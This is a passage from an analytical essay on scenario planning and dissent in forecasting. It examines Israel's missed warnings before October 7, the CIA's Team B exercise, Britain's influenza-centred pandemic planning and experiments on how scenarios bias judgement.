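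The plan also went far beyond anything the army had prepared for. Southern Command measured its defences against a reference scenario, and the most extreme version had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Hamas had more than 60 crossing points, according to DW's report of the army's findings. A Southern Command document of about 60 pages from November 2022 had one page on a large above-ground assault, described as a "raid". Few officers knew the whole story. Some who reviewed the plan in the last year did not know that its core dated from 2018, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it after the war had begun. The General Staff worried most about Gaza's 15,000 or so rockets and focused most of its intelligence effort on them.

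A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, tried hardest to change this. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an e-mail in which the sergeant told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had already practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer had called the idea a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When the sergeant warned again at the end of September, the officer postponed the discussion until after the autumn holidays. The army discharged the officer in 2026.

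The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report based on a letter that the unit's head wrote that December. He wrote that he had challenged the assessment that Hamas wanted quiet, doing so four times in one week. He sent papers to all senior decision-makers in the army and government on 21 and 26 September, and he spoke at two intelligence meetings on the 26th and 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

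Separately, the Israeli army had set up red teams to re-examine whether Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view that it was. Their next deadline was in November.

Within days of each other, one group of official sceptics was right and another was wrong, and a general who consulted both would have had little reason to move troops. The advocate's case, as reported, was about motive and gave no date, place or method. Most Israeli officers would have taken a "confrontation" with Hamas to mean rockets, so the advocate's superiors could have believed him and still left the border thinly guarded. The sergeant's evidence showed how Hamas would attack, but it reached only mid-ranking officers, who thought the idea fanciful.

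In February 2025, the Israeli army published a summary of its own inquiries into the October 7 attack. "Oct. 7 was a complete failure," one official said in PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*. Another said that over the years nobody had held a deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?", according to JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, even though Israel had maintained an office for about half a century to ask that question.

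Shin Bet published its findings the following month. From the evening of 5 October, 45 Israeli SIM cards had gradually become active in Gaza, a possible sign of an attack. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents discounted them because about as many had become active at the same time a year earlier. Analysts in 1973 had explained the Egyptian exercise in the same way. In both cases the earlier event had come to nothing, so the new one looked harmless.

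In November 2025 a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 inquiries and named six main causes of the October 7 failure. One was a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall, according to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel also faulted the Operations Directorate for failing to prepare for a surprise war, much as the Agranat Commission had faulted the army for having no plan to fight without warning.

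Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led the review of how the army handled the plan. In July 2026 he said that the plan had lain "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). He was shocked to learn that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and understood the culture. His mandate covers only the military. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry like Agranat's.

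That gap matters because government policy also rested on the assumption about Hamas. Between 2021 and 2023 Israel avoided striking Hamas operatives in order to separate the group from Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed movement. Stein (2024) argues that accounts of the surprise must include the worldviews and priorities of political leaders as well as the errors of analysts. If Stein is right, a devil's advocate inside military intelligence needed to persuade ministers as well as analysts, and ministers would have had to admit that their policy had failed.

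### "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism"

Three weeks after the 1973 attack, the CIA's director, William Colby, wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, that "somehow" his analysts needed an automatic challenge to their consensus. His staff predicted in a memo that everyone would want such a mechanism but disagree over the details. According to declassified papers Marchio examined, General Daniel Graham had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, liked the result, and asked how to make the role permanent.

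Colby's staff then interviewed the managers who would have to work with a devil's advocate, and most opposed the idea. Some said that an advocate who has to disagree takes increasingly extreme positions, and that everyone in the room knows it is an act. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agency itself did not believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for the main estimates, wrote in a reply titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. The staff paper noted that the options "least likely to have a real impact" were generally the ones managers found most acceptable.

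Even the opponents made an exception for judgements that would be disastrous if wrong. In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, proposed, as a compromise, appointing an advocate only for papers that were unusually significant, clearly controversial, or very damaging if mistaken. This rule was sensible because it chose what to challenge by the harm an error could do, regardless of how likely the error seemed. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

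### Twelve weeks with Team B

The next challenge came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens who thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In August 1975 the board asked for a competing analysis. Colby put it off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

In each of the three contests, "Team A" consisted of the government analysts already working on the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose outsiders for "Team B". According to Marchio, the two B teams that examined Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without fuss. The third, which examined Soviet aims, is the one people mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members were overwhelmingly critics of détente, the policy of easing relations with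 Moscow. They included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and General Graham, who had wanted devil's advocates two years earlier.

Pipes's panel accused the CIA of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American analysts thought nuclear war was unwinnable and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The panel believed that Moscow rejected mutual deterrence and sought the superiority to fight and win a nuclear war. It added that the CIA examined Soviet weapons programmes one by one and missed what they amounted to together. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction from an American defence institute, argues that analysts still make some of these mistakes.

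The panel had a point, because during the 1960s the estimates had repeatedly predicted fewer Soviet missiles than Moscow went on to build. In their own report, the members of Team B admitted that they had worked in haste, with at most twelve weeks to absorb a vast amount of material, and that the result had flaws.

Somebody leaked the report almost immediately, which angered Bush. In January 1977 newspapers reported that the official estimate of Soviet aims had changed from parity to superiority. Gil, in *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals Causes Controversy Among Observers*, attributed the change largely to the outsiders. The estimate might have changed anyway, since the Soviet Union was deploying a new generation of missiles.

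The effect on budgets is harder to trace. Several panel members joined the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending, and some later served under Ronald Reagan. Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official who wrote a history of the episode, holds Team B partly responsible for the arms build-up of the 1980s. But spending was already rising under Jimmy Carter, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have pushed it up anyway. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, Pipes presented it as part of the reason American strategists had moved away from mutual assured destruction.

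Cahn compared the panel's claims with what the Soviet Union built. Team B thought Moscow might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one unnoticed. By that reasoning, no evidence could have lowered its estimate. The CIA's own later review found that its estimates from the mid-1970s onwards had also overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its nuclear forces.

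The evidence on Soviet thinking is more mixed. Warsaw Pact plans revealed after the Cold War included early nuclear strikes across western Europe, which supports Pipes's account of how Soviet generals prepared. But former Soviet officials have described political leaders who dreaded a nuclear war, which counts against the claim that they expected to win one.

A subcommittee of the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the affair in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The subcommittee saw merit in competing analyses but objected that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. Senators disagreed and attached separate views. Gary Hart thought the leaks served a campaign for new weapons, while Malcolm Wallop sided with Team B.

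### Ignored, or believed too much

The managers who told Colby's staff that a devil's advocate is putting on an act had identified the main reason advocates are ignored. Suppose an agency's consensus is wrong on one major judgement in fifty, and the advocate writes against all fifty. The advocate will be wrong 49 times, so a minister learns nothing from the fact that the advocate dissents. Acting on every memo makes sense only if the precaution costs less than a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent. Calling up an army's reserves might cost more than that. Posting a few more companies on the Gaza border over a holiday would probably have cost less, but nobody seems to have asked the generals to make that comparison.

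Dissent is stronger evidence when nobody has assigned it, because the dissenter takes a personal risk. The lieutenant of 1973 and the sergeant of 2023 were junior, had studied the raw material and had nothing to gain by annoying their superiors. An organisation that receives such warnings only once in several years should treat each one as significant, but both times a single superior was able to stop the warning. Kuperwasser's office had direct access to the top, which the sergeant lacked. Passing on warnings from below might have been a better use of that access than writing another contrary essay.

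Team B had the opposite problem. Its members believed what they wrote and had powerful friends, and no other team was assigned to criticize their work. Their subject made this worse, because arguments about missile accuracy can rest on test data, but Soviet intentions were open to almost any interpretation, and the advisory board had chosen members who already agreed with one another. Unlike an Israeli-style devil's advocate, who argues for the neglected view and then returns to other work, Team B's members wanted to replace the central scenario with their own, and for several years they largely succeeded.

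### Supposing it has happened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies returned to alternative analysis with more effort. Two days later the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell", whose papers were meant to provoke thought and carried no official authority. Their unofficial status addressed the old worry about confusing policymakers, but it also made the papers easier to ignore. A 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out alternative analysis.

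A government manual of March 2009 on structured analytic techniques describes four contrarian methods. Two of them are devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B, in which two groups build the best case for rival views. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote much of the literature on analysts' biases, regretted the name Team A/Team B because it reminded him of "entrenched warfare". The other two methods are closer to what Shell's planners did in 1985, when they told managers to imagine that the oil price had already collapsed.

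In *high-impact, low-probability analysis*, the analyst starts with an event that most colleagues think unlikely and that would do great harm. The analyst describes one or more ways it could happen, including what might trigger each, and lists the signs that would appear along the way. In *"What if?" analysis*, the analyst assumes the event has already happened, works backwards to explain how, and then asks which of the earlier steps would be visible today.

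As in Shell's exercise, participants don't have to expect the event. An officer in Gaza in 2023 could have kept believing that Hamas was deterred while supposing that it had overrun the division one holiday morning. Working backwards, the officer would have seen that Hamas needed fighters trained to seize villages, a way to blind the cameras on the fence, and explosives to breach it. Hamas had rehearsed seizing villages, and Turgeman's panel found that it had spent the previous year improving its ability to blind the cameras and breach the fence. Each sign had an innocent explanation, but a list written in advance would have made it harder to explain the signs away one at a time.

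A "what if" paper is as easy to ignore as any other memo unless someone is responsible for tracking the warning signs it lists and someone has decided in advance what the army will do when the third sign appears. Southern Command had already described the assault in a one-page document in November 2022, but took no extra precautions as a result.

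## Britain's pandemic plan and its single worst case

Israel's Southern Command prepared for an attack much smaller than the one that came. British officials' main pandemic scenario, by contrast, was deadlier than Covid-19 turned out to be, yet Britain was still badly prepared. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials wrote the scenario, an influenza pandemic, to show how bad a pandemic could get, but they also came to treat it as a description of what any pandemic would be like.

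### How a danger gets its worst case

The National Security Risk Assessment, the British government's classified list of dangers, took its present form in 2019. Before that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, kept two lists. Infectious diseases were generally on the list of domestic emergencies, which looked five years ahead. Since 2008 the Cabinet Office has also published a version for the public, the National Risk Register.

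Under the 2019 guidance on reasonable worst cases, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lead departments should describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each danger in enough detail for planners to work from. A hospital manager, for example, can prepare for a pandemic only if given a number of patients to plan for. The scenarios also let officials compare unlike dangers, since a flood and an epidemic can go on the same chart only if somebody has specified how large each one is.

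Unlike most planners, the Cabinet Office set a numerical threshold for plausibility. In 2014 and 2016 it left out any danger with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. A coronavirus pandemic would very probably have met that threshold, since two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had infected people since 2002. But planners didn't write a scenario for one, so they never had to estimate its likelihood.

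### Influenza and everything else

The UK Government's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* based its worst case on the influenza of the twentieth century. Up to half the population would fall ill, in one or more 15-week waves, and up to 2.5% of those people would die. In a population of 60 million, that means up to 30 million ill and 750,000 dead. By 2019 the population had grown and the figure for deaths was 820,000. The government's risk assessments also included a scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza.

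| Year | Influenza pandemic | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million ill | 101–1,000 deaths, 2,000–10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |

According to Hallett, the health department modelled the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which caused one confirmed infection and no deaths in Britain. The expert committee that advised the department in 2013 thought a similar outbreak likely, but added that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department used the committee's estimate without acting on this caveat.

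Covid-19 killed over 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026). That is about a thousand times the number of deaths in the 2019 scenario for a new disease and about a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario.

Some of the gap between the two scenarios came from different assumptions about control measures. The influenza figures left out any measures to slow the disease, because officials could not predict how well those would work. In the 2019 scenario for a new disease, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control.

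The likelihood given for the influenza scenario was also misleading. The 2019 entry, another document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives a risk of 3–4% a year, because there had been four influenza pandemics in a hundred years. But that is the rate for influenza pandemics of any severity, and the deadliest of the four, in 1918–19, killed 200,000 to 250,000 people in Britain, when the population was smaller. Officials acknowledged in the 2016 entry that a very infectious and very severe influenza was less likely than influenza in general, though they could not say how much less. Even so, a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put a 3% chance of a pandemic next to 750,000 deaths.

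Multiplying those two numbers gives 22,500 expected deaths a year from influenza. An outbreak like SARS every year would have added only 200. On those figures, a civil servant with a small budget was right to spend nearly all of it on influenza.

Including a coronavirus pandemic among the scenarios would have changed the comparison. If officials had judged it a tenth as likely as an influenza pandemic and half as deadly, its expected toll would have been 0.3% of 375,000, or 1,125 deaths a year, more than five times the maximum for the SARS-sized outbreak. These numbers are invented, but officials would have had to debate the real ones if the scenario had been on the list.

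### Planning to cope

The 2011 strategy held that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new influenza virus abroad or on its arrival in Britain, so the plan was mainly to look after the sick and manage the deaths. In the 2016 risk assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials told local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks and with half of them in three weeks. Local services would need further support to cope with the full 750,000.

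The strategy included advice to stay at home when ill, wash hands and limit close contact. Otherwise the government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible. The strategy did not cover *suppression*, cutting transmission enough to shrink the epidemic.

Britain handled rare and dangerous new diseases differently, by isolating each patient and tracing the people they had met. But it could do this only on a small scale. England had four specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind, each with two beds. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the agency then responsible for outbreaks, told the inquiry that his organisation regarded a few hundred cases as large-scale and had never planned for mass testing or mass contact tracing. Covid-19 called for isolation and contact tracing on a huge scale, but Britain's plan for an outbreak that large was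 to endure it rather than stop it.

Other preparations were missing for much the same reason. In 2016 the health department paused its study of quarantine in East Asia to save staff time, and it did not agree a programme of emergency plans and quarantine facilities for ports until November 2019. Nobody had assessed the risks of a lockdown. The one in 2020 contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for asking everyone to stay at home for months. The risk assessments had repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when Hallett asked for it, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

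Stockpiles should have carried over best from influenza planning to Covid-19, since masks and gowns are useful against both diseases, while an influenza vaccine is not. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, said that the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment, but that some places ran short and staff had to use the wrong kind. Hancock blamed difficulties in getting supplies out of the stores quickly. In Scotland, officials had not finished the work on fitting masks to individual staff that an earlier exercise had recommended. So even where the scenario was a reasonable guide to what to buy, officials had done too little to make sure that the equipment would reach staff and fit them.

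### Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016, British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. They held it after the chief medical officer raised concerns about how Britain would handle a large outbreak, according to Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016). The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, and considered putting contacts in hotels.

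They ended with 12 actions, including planning how to scale up testing, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department did not assign any of them to anyone. It partly completed some, but it never wrote the briefing or finished the work on quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016, with more than 950 participants over three days. It was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. By then the virus was widespread, so participants did not practise containing it. The report on the exercise found that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

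Britain wasn't ready for influenza either, which complicates the idea that influenza crowded out everything else. Planners had made it their central scenario, and the Cygnus exercise had shown that they weren't prepared for it. In February 2017 ministers agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to slow transmission and plan for pandemics with different characteristics. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board but left both tasks out of its work plan. Preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal then took up staff time, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still unfinished.

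### Could planners have covered everything?

Hallett listed reliance on a single scenario as the first of five flaws in Britain's risk assessment. Officials had also thought too little about preventing a disease from spreading, about how one emergency can set off another, and about already vulnerable people. They had not connected the risks to what the country could do about them. She rejected the claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

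Her third recommendation was that the governments of the United Kingdom should move away from single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, considering how to prevent each emergency and whether the country has the capacity to respond. She also wanted them to give less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised in a 2021 review. Evidence from Mark Sedwill, Britain's most senior civil servant when the pandemic began, supports this. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, he said the government acted slowly in early 2020 partly because it was too focused on how likely the worst case was. Still, a department with a limited budget can't ignore likelihood altogether, even if it needs only a break-even figure like the water authority's.

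Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team from 2016 to 2020, gave the main defence of the old system, arguing that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her team aimed to use good risk assessment to identify useful capabilities and then adapt them quickly. She also said the team did not have the staff to write many pandemic scenarios. The 2011 strategy was meant to be adaptable to a disease such as SARS, an idea officials described as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

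Hammond was right that influenza deserved the most attention. Experts across the Western world ranked it as the greatest threat of its kind, and Hallett agrees that it still is. The claim about flexibility is much weaker, because planners can adapt only what already exists, such as a laboratory network. When Covid-19 arrived, the government largely abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that officials had devised lockdown as they went along, with no guidelines for when to use it.

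Cost is a real problem, as Pierre Wack found at Shell's French subsidiary, but planners don't need a complete plan for every disease. They can sketch plans for several diseases and look for preparations that help with most of them. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, called these the "building blocks" of a response. For example, testing that laboratories can expand quickly helps against influenza, coronaviruses and many other infections, though someone still has to develop the test for each one.

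Hancock, unlike Hallett, said that assuming a pandemic's effects were unavoidable did far more damage than choosing influenza over a coronavirus. If so, a wider range of scenarios would not have been enough, because officials could have added a coronavirus that killed 400,000 people and planned to cope with those deaths too. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, and he had run the department for about 18 months without changing it. But he is probably right that a scenario is of limited use unless planners also ask what would stop the pandemic. Still, a coronavirus scenario might have prompted that question, because health workers had already used contact tracing against SARS and MERS.

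South Korea and Taiwan offer some evidence that preparing to stop a virus was feasible. Both scaled up testing quickly in early 2020 and isolated people who might be infected. Neither case shows that writing more scenarios works, because both countries had learned from serious outbreaks of their own. Britain could have learned from South Korea's experience without having such an outbreak itself, but the health department never wrote the briefing.

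### What had changed by 2026

In its response to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) said it "broadly agrees" with her recommendations, but it kept the system of lead departments, which she wanted to abolish for the largest emergencies. Instead, it gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role in planning for those emergencies. According to a July 2025 progress report, officials now update the risk assessment several times a year, and panels of outside experts challenge its assumptions. The government also began working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial method that considers a broader range of scenarios alongside the country's ability to respond. It promised a separate review, starting in late 2025, of how to make alternative scenarios more prominent.

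The clearest break came in March 2026, when the government replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. Planners must now prepare for diseases that spread by any of five main routes: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, or through carriers such as mosquitoes. The new strategy emphasises equipment, trained people and infrastructure that can be used against many diseases. Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* reports that the plans include expanding capacity to test the whole population, which the old planners had never intended. The strategy, which covers England, describes capabilities to build by 2030 but is not a plan for running the response.

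The risk register has changed less. Officials published the latest edition in July 2026, with 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they still write a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its impact from 1 to 5. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. The pandemic entry now concerns "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown future disease. Officials give it the highest impact score and a 5–25% likelihood, and assume that half the population falls ill. A separate entry covers smaller outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola.

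The register still has one huge pandemic and one much smaller outbreak, although the pandemic no longer has to be influenza. The 2025 edition gave 840,000 deaths for a respiratory pandemic that nobody tried to slow. That is 2.5% of half of a population of about 67 million, the same proportions as in the 2011 influenza scenario. The old estimate of a 3–4% chance a year also works out at about 14–18% over five years, well inside the new range. Officials may therefore still be pairing the chance of any pandemic with the deaths from a very bad one. That is acceptable for judging how many hospital beds the country might need, but it overstates the danger of a pandemic when officials compare it with other risks.

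The guide describes AI as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier, and as a long-term risk that officials assess by a separate method.

The government tested its new thinking in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise Britain has held, over three days in September and October 2025. A ministerial statement reproduced on Parallel Parliament (2025) describes the disease as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Officials deliberately chose a disease unlike those in recent pandemics. The first day covered the disease's emergence and the second its containment, so participants practised the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped.

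Pegasus still used only one disease, and ministers expect its lessons to apply to others, as their predecessors did with influenza. That expectation is more reasonable this time, because the strategy no longer rests on a single disease. The government planned a further exercise on recovery for summer 2026 and promised in the House of Lords to report the findings that winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022, more than six years after it took place.

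## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

Researchers cannot test how Britain would have prepared in the 2010s if a coronavirus pandemic had been on its list of risks. Psychologists can test the effect of scenarios on a much smaller scale by giving them to some people and not to others, then comparing their answers. Almost all of these experiments measure an opinion, or a choice made in one sitting, which is very different from a health department's decision about what to stockpile.

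### A chain likelier than one of its links

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

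Those two figures cannot both be right. Every case in which Russia invades Poland and relations are suspended in 1983 is also a case in which relations are suspended. The suspension could also follow a spy scandal or a crisis over Berlin, so it must be at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together. Psychologists call the mistake of rating the combination as more likely the *conjunction fallacy*.

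Tversky and Kahneman think that when a scenario includes a cause, people answer an easier question. People judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded, which might be 40%, and this high figure, they suggest, raises their estimate for the whole chain of events. Answers to a question about a man chosen at random from a health survey support this. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

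Wording probably explains part of the error. Some psychologists argue that people take "probable" to mean something like "believable", and that the error largely disappears when the question asks for numbers of people. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when they left out the word and asked 59 students to choose between two bets on a die with four green faces and two red ones. One bet would win if the rolls came up red, green, red, red, red. The other needed the same five rolls followed by a green, and 63% preferred it, although it could never win when the shorter one lost.

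The Istanbul experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Forecasters who got the short question may not have thought of Poland, in which case the story described a possible cause they had missed. The gap is still large enough to change a decision. The water authority's plan for a dam failure was worth its cost if the probability of a failure was above 0.4%. An official who reacted as the forecasters did would reject the plan after reading the words "dam failure" and approve it after reading how an earthquake cracked the dam.

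Scenarios can also make a danger look less likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias judgement towards outcomes reached by a series of likely steps and against outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a project has ten independent stages, each with a 95% chance of going well. The chance that all ten go well is about 60%, so the project has about a 40% chance of failing. Yet any single failure scenario, such as the software arriving late at stage seven, has a probability of 5% or less. A planner who judges the danger by its most plausible scenario alone will underestimate it.

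### Wider ranges and overfull totals

If one scenario pulls an estimate towards itself, several contrasting scenarios might pull it in different directions and leave people less sure of any one future. Schoemaker published a test of this in 1993. MBA students each chose a strategic issue, forecast quantities that mattered to it, such as a profit margin, and gave a range they thought 90% likely to contain the true value. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

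People's ranges are usually too narrow, so widening them was a change in the right direction. Schoemaker thought the benefit came from using one bias to counter another. Detail makes each scenario more convincing than it should be, so a manager who had been sure of one future begins to believe in several.

The experiment had no control group, however, and a later one by Kuhn and Sniezek, which had one, had the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than students who read none (described in Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

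In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noted that confidence fell when participants wrote the scenarios themselves and rose when researchers supplied them. If this is the reason for the difference, planners should have managers do more of the writing. But the experiments of 1993 and 1996 also differed in their participants and questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, distinguishes direct replications, which repeat an experiment unchanged, from conceptual ones, which test the same idea in another way. Repeating either experiment with one feature changed at a time would help more here than another new design.

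For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios of a country's future. As they considered each scenario in detail, many raised its probability without lowering the others, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. This effect was strongest among the experts who were most open to rival views.

Suppose an expert gives 50% to a country staying united, 40% to it loosening into a federation and 30% to it breaking up. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 42%, 33% and 25%, which are consistent but may still be wrong. A planning team that never writes down numbers can make the same error without noticing, because its members can call every scenario "quite likely".

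### Ports, highways and fish

Phadnis and colleagues tested professional planners in three workshops at American transport agencies and a port. The invited experts, including company chiefs and government planners, judged investments in roads, railways and harbours for the next thirty years. They answered a questionnaire some days before the workshop, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and a third time after hearing how groups with other scenarios had judged the same projects.

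In the first workshop, 55% of judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, and in the second almost 70% did. Average confidence barely moved, going from 81.1% to 81.4% in the second workshop. The scenario experts had worked on influenced whether they came to see particular projects more or less favourably. When a project suited an expert's scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When a project looked wasteful in the scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed their judgements about half as often as the rest.

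These workshops had no control group either, and people who answer the same questionnaire twice change some answers anyway. The direction of the changes is better evidence than the fact that answers changed, because the researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random. But the groups' own votes decided which projects counted as useful in a scenario, so an expert who had just put poker chips on a new rail line may have recommended it an hour later partly to be consistent.

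The third workshop comes closest to a planning decision. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside (the most flexible). They chose specific projects 65% of the time before the scenarios and 50% afterwards, while the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have kept choosing specific projects so often because they thought American roads and bridges were in such poor condition that they needed work in any future.

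*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with the uncertainty described by either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those given scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. The main reason seems to be that they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is the best experimental support for the hope that scenarios make planners consider bad outcomes, and it measured what people chose, which counts for more than how confident they said they were.

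Two laboratory studies with business tasks also found benefits from using scenarios. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, worked with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning weakened the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a strategy game could succeed only by abandoning an approach that had stopped working. Those who analysed several scenarios were more willing to switch, though how much the analysis helped depended on how well they had been doing before.

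There is much less evidence about whole organisations. One field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may simply be more likely to use it. The experts in their own experiments were not accountable for their recommendations, used the scenarios for a single day, and were not tested later to see whether the effect had lasted. At Shell, Wack found that most decision centres went on as before even after managers had heard a persuasive presentation. These experiments would not have detected that kind of failure to act on scenarios.

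### Two scenarios that made forecasts worse

Companies often give planners an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to remind them that sales may vary. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, tested this practice on 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw charts of twenty weeks' sales for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's sales, and divided a factory's capacity among the products. One group saw only the charts, while the others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded either mildly or strongly.

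The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random variation to a constant true demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was close to the average of past sales. Students with only the charts missed 125 by about 17 units on average, those with scenarios missed by about 24, and standard forecasting software missed by 11.

Students given scenarios also made worse production plans. They would have sold an expected 628 units with mild scenarios and 643 with strong ones, compared with 665 for students without scenarios. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with the software's, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the poorer forecasts probably caused the poorer plans.

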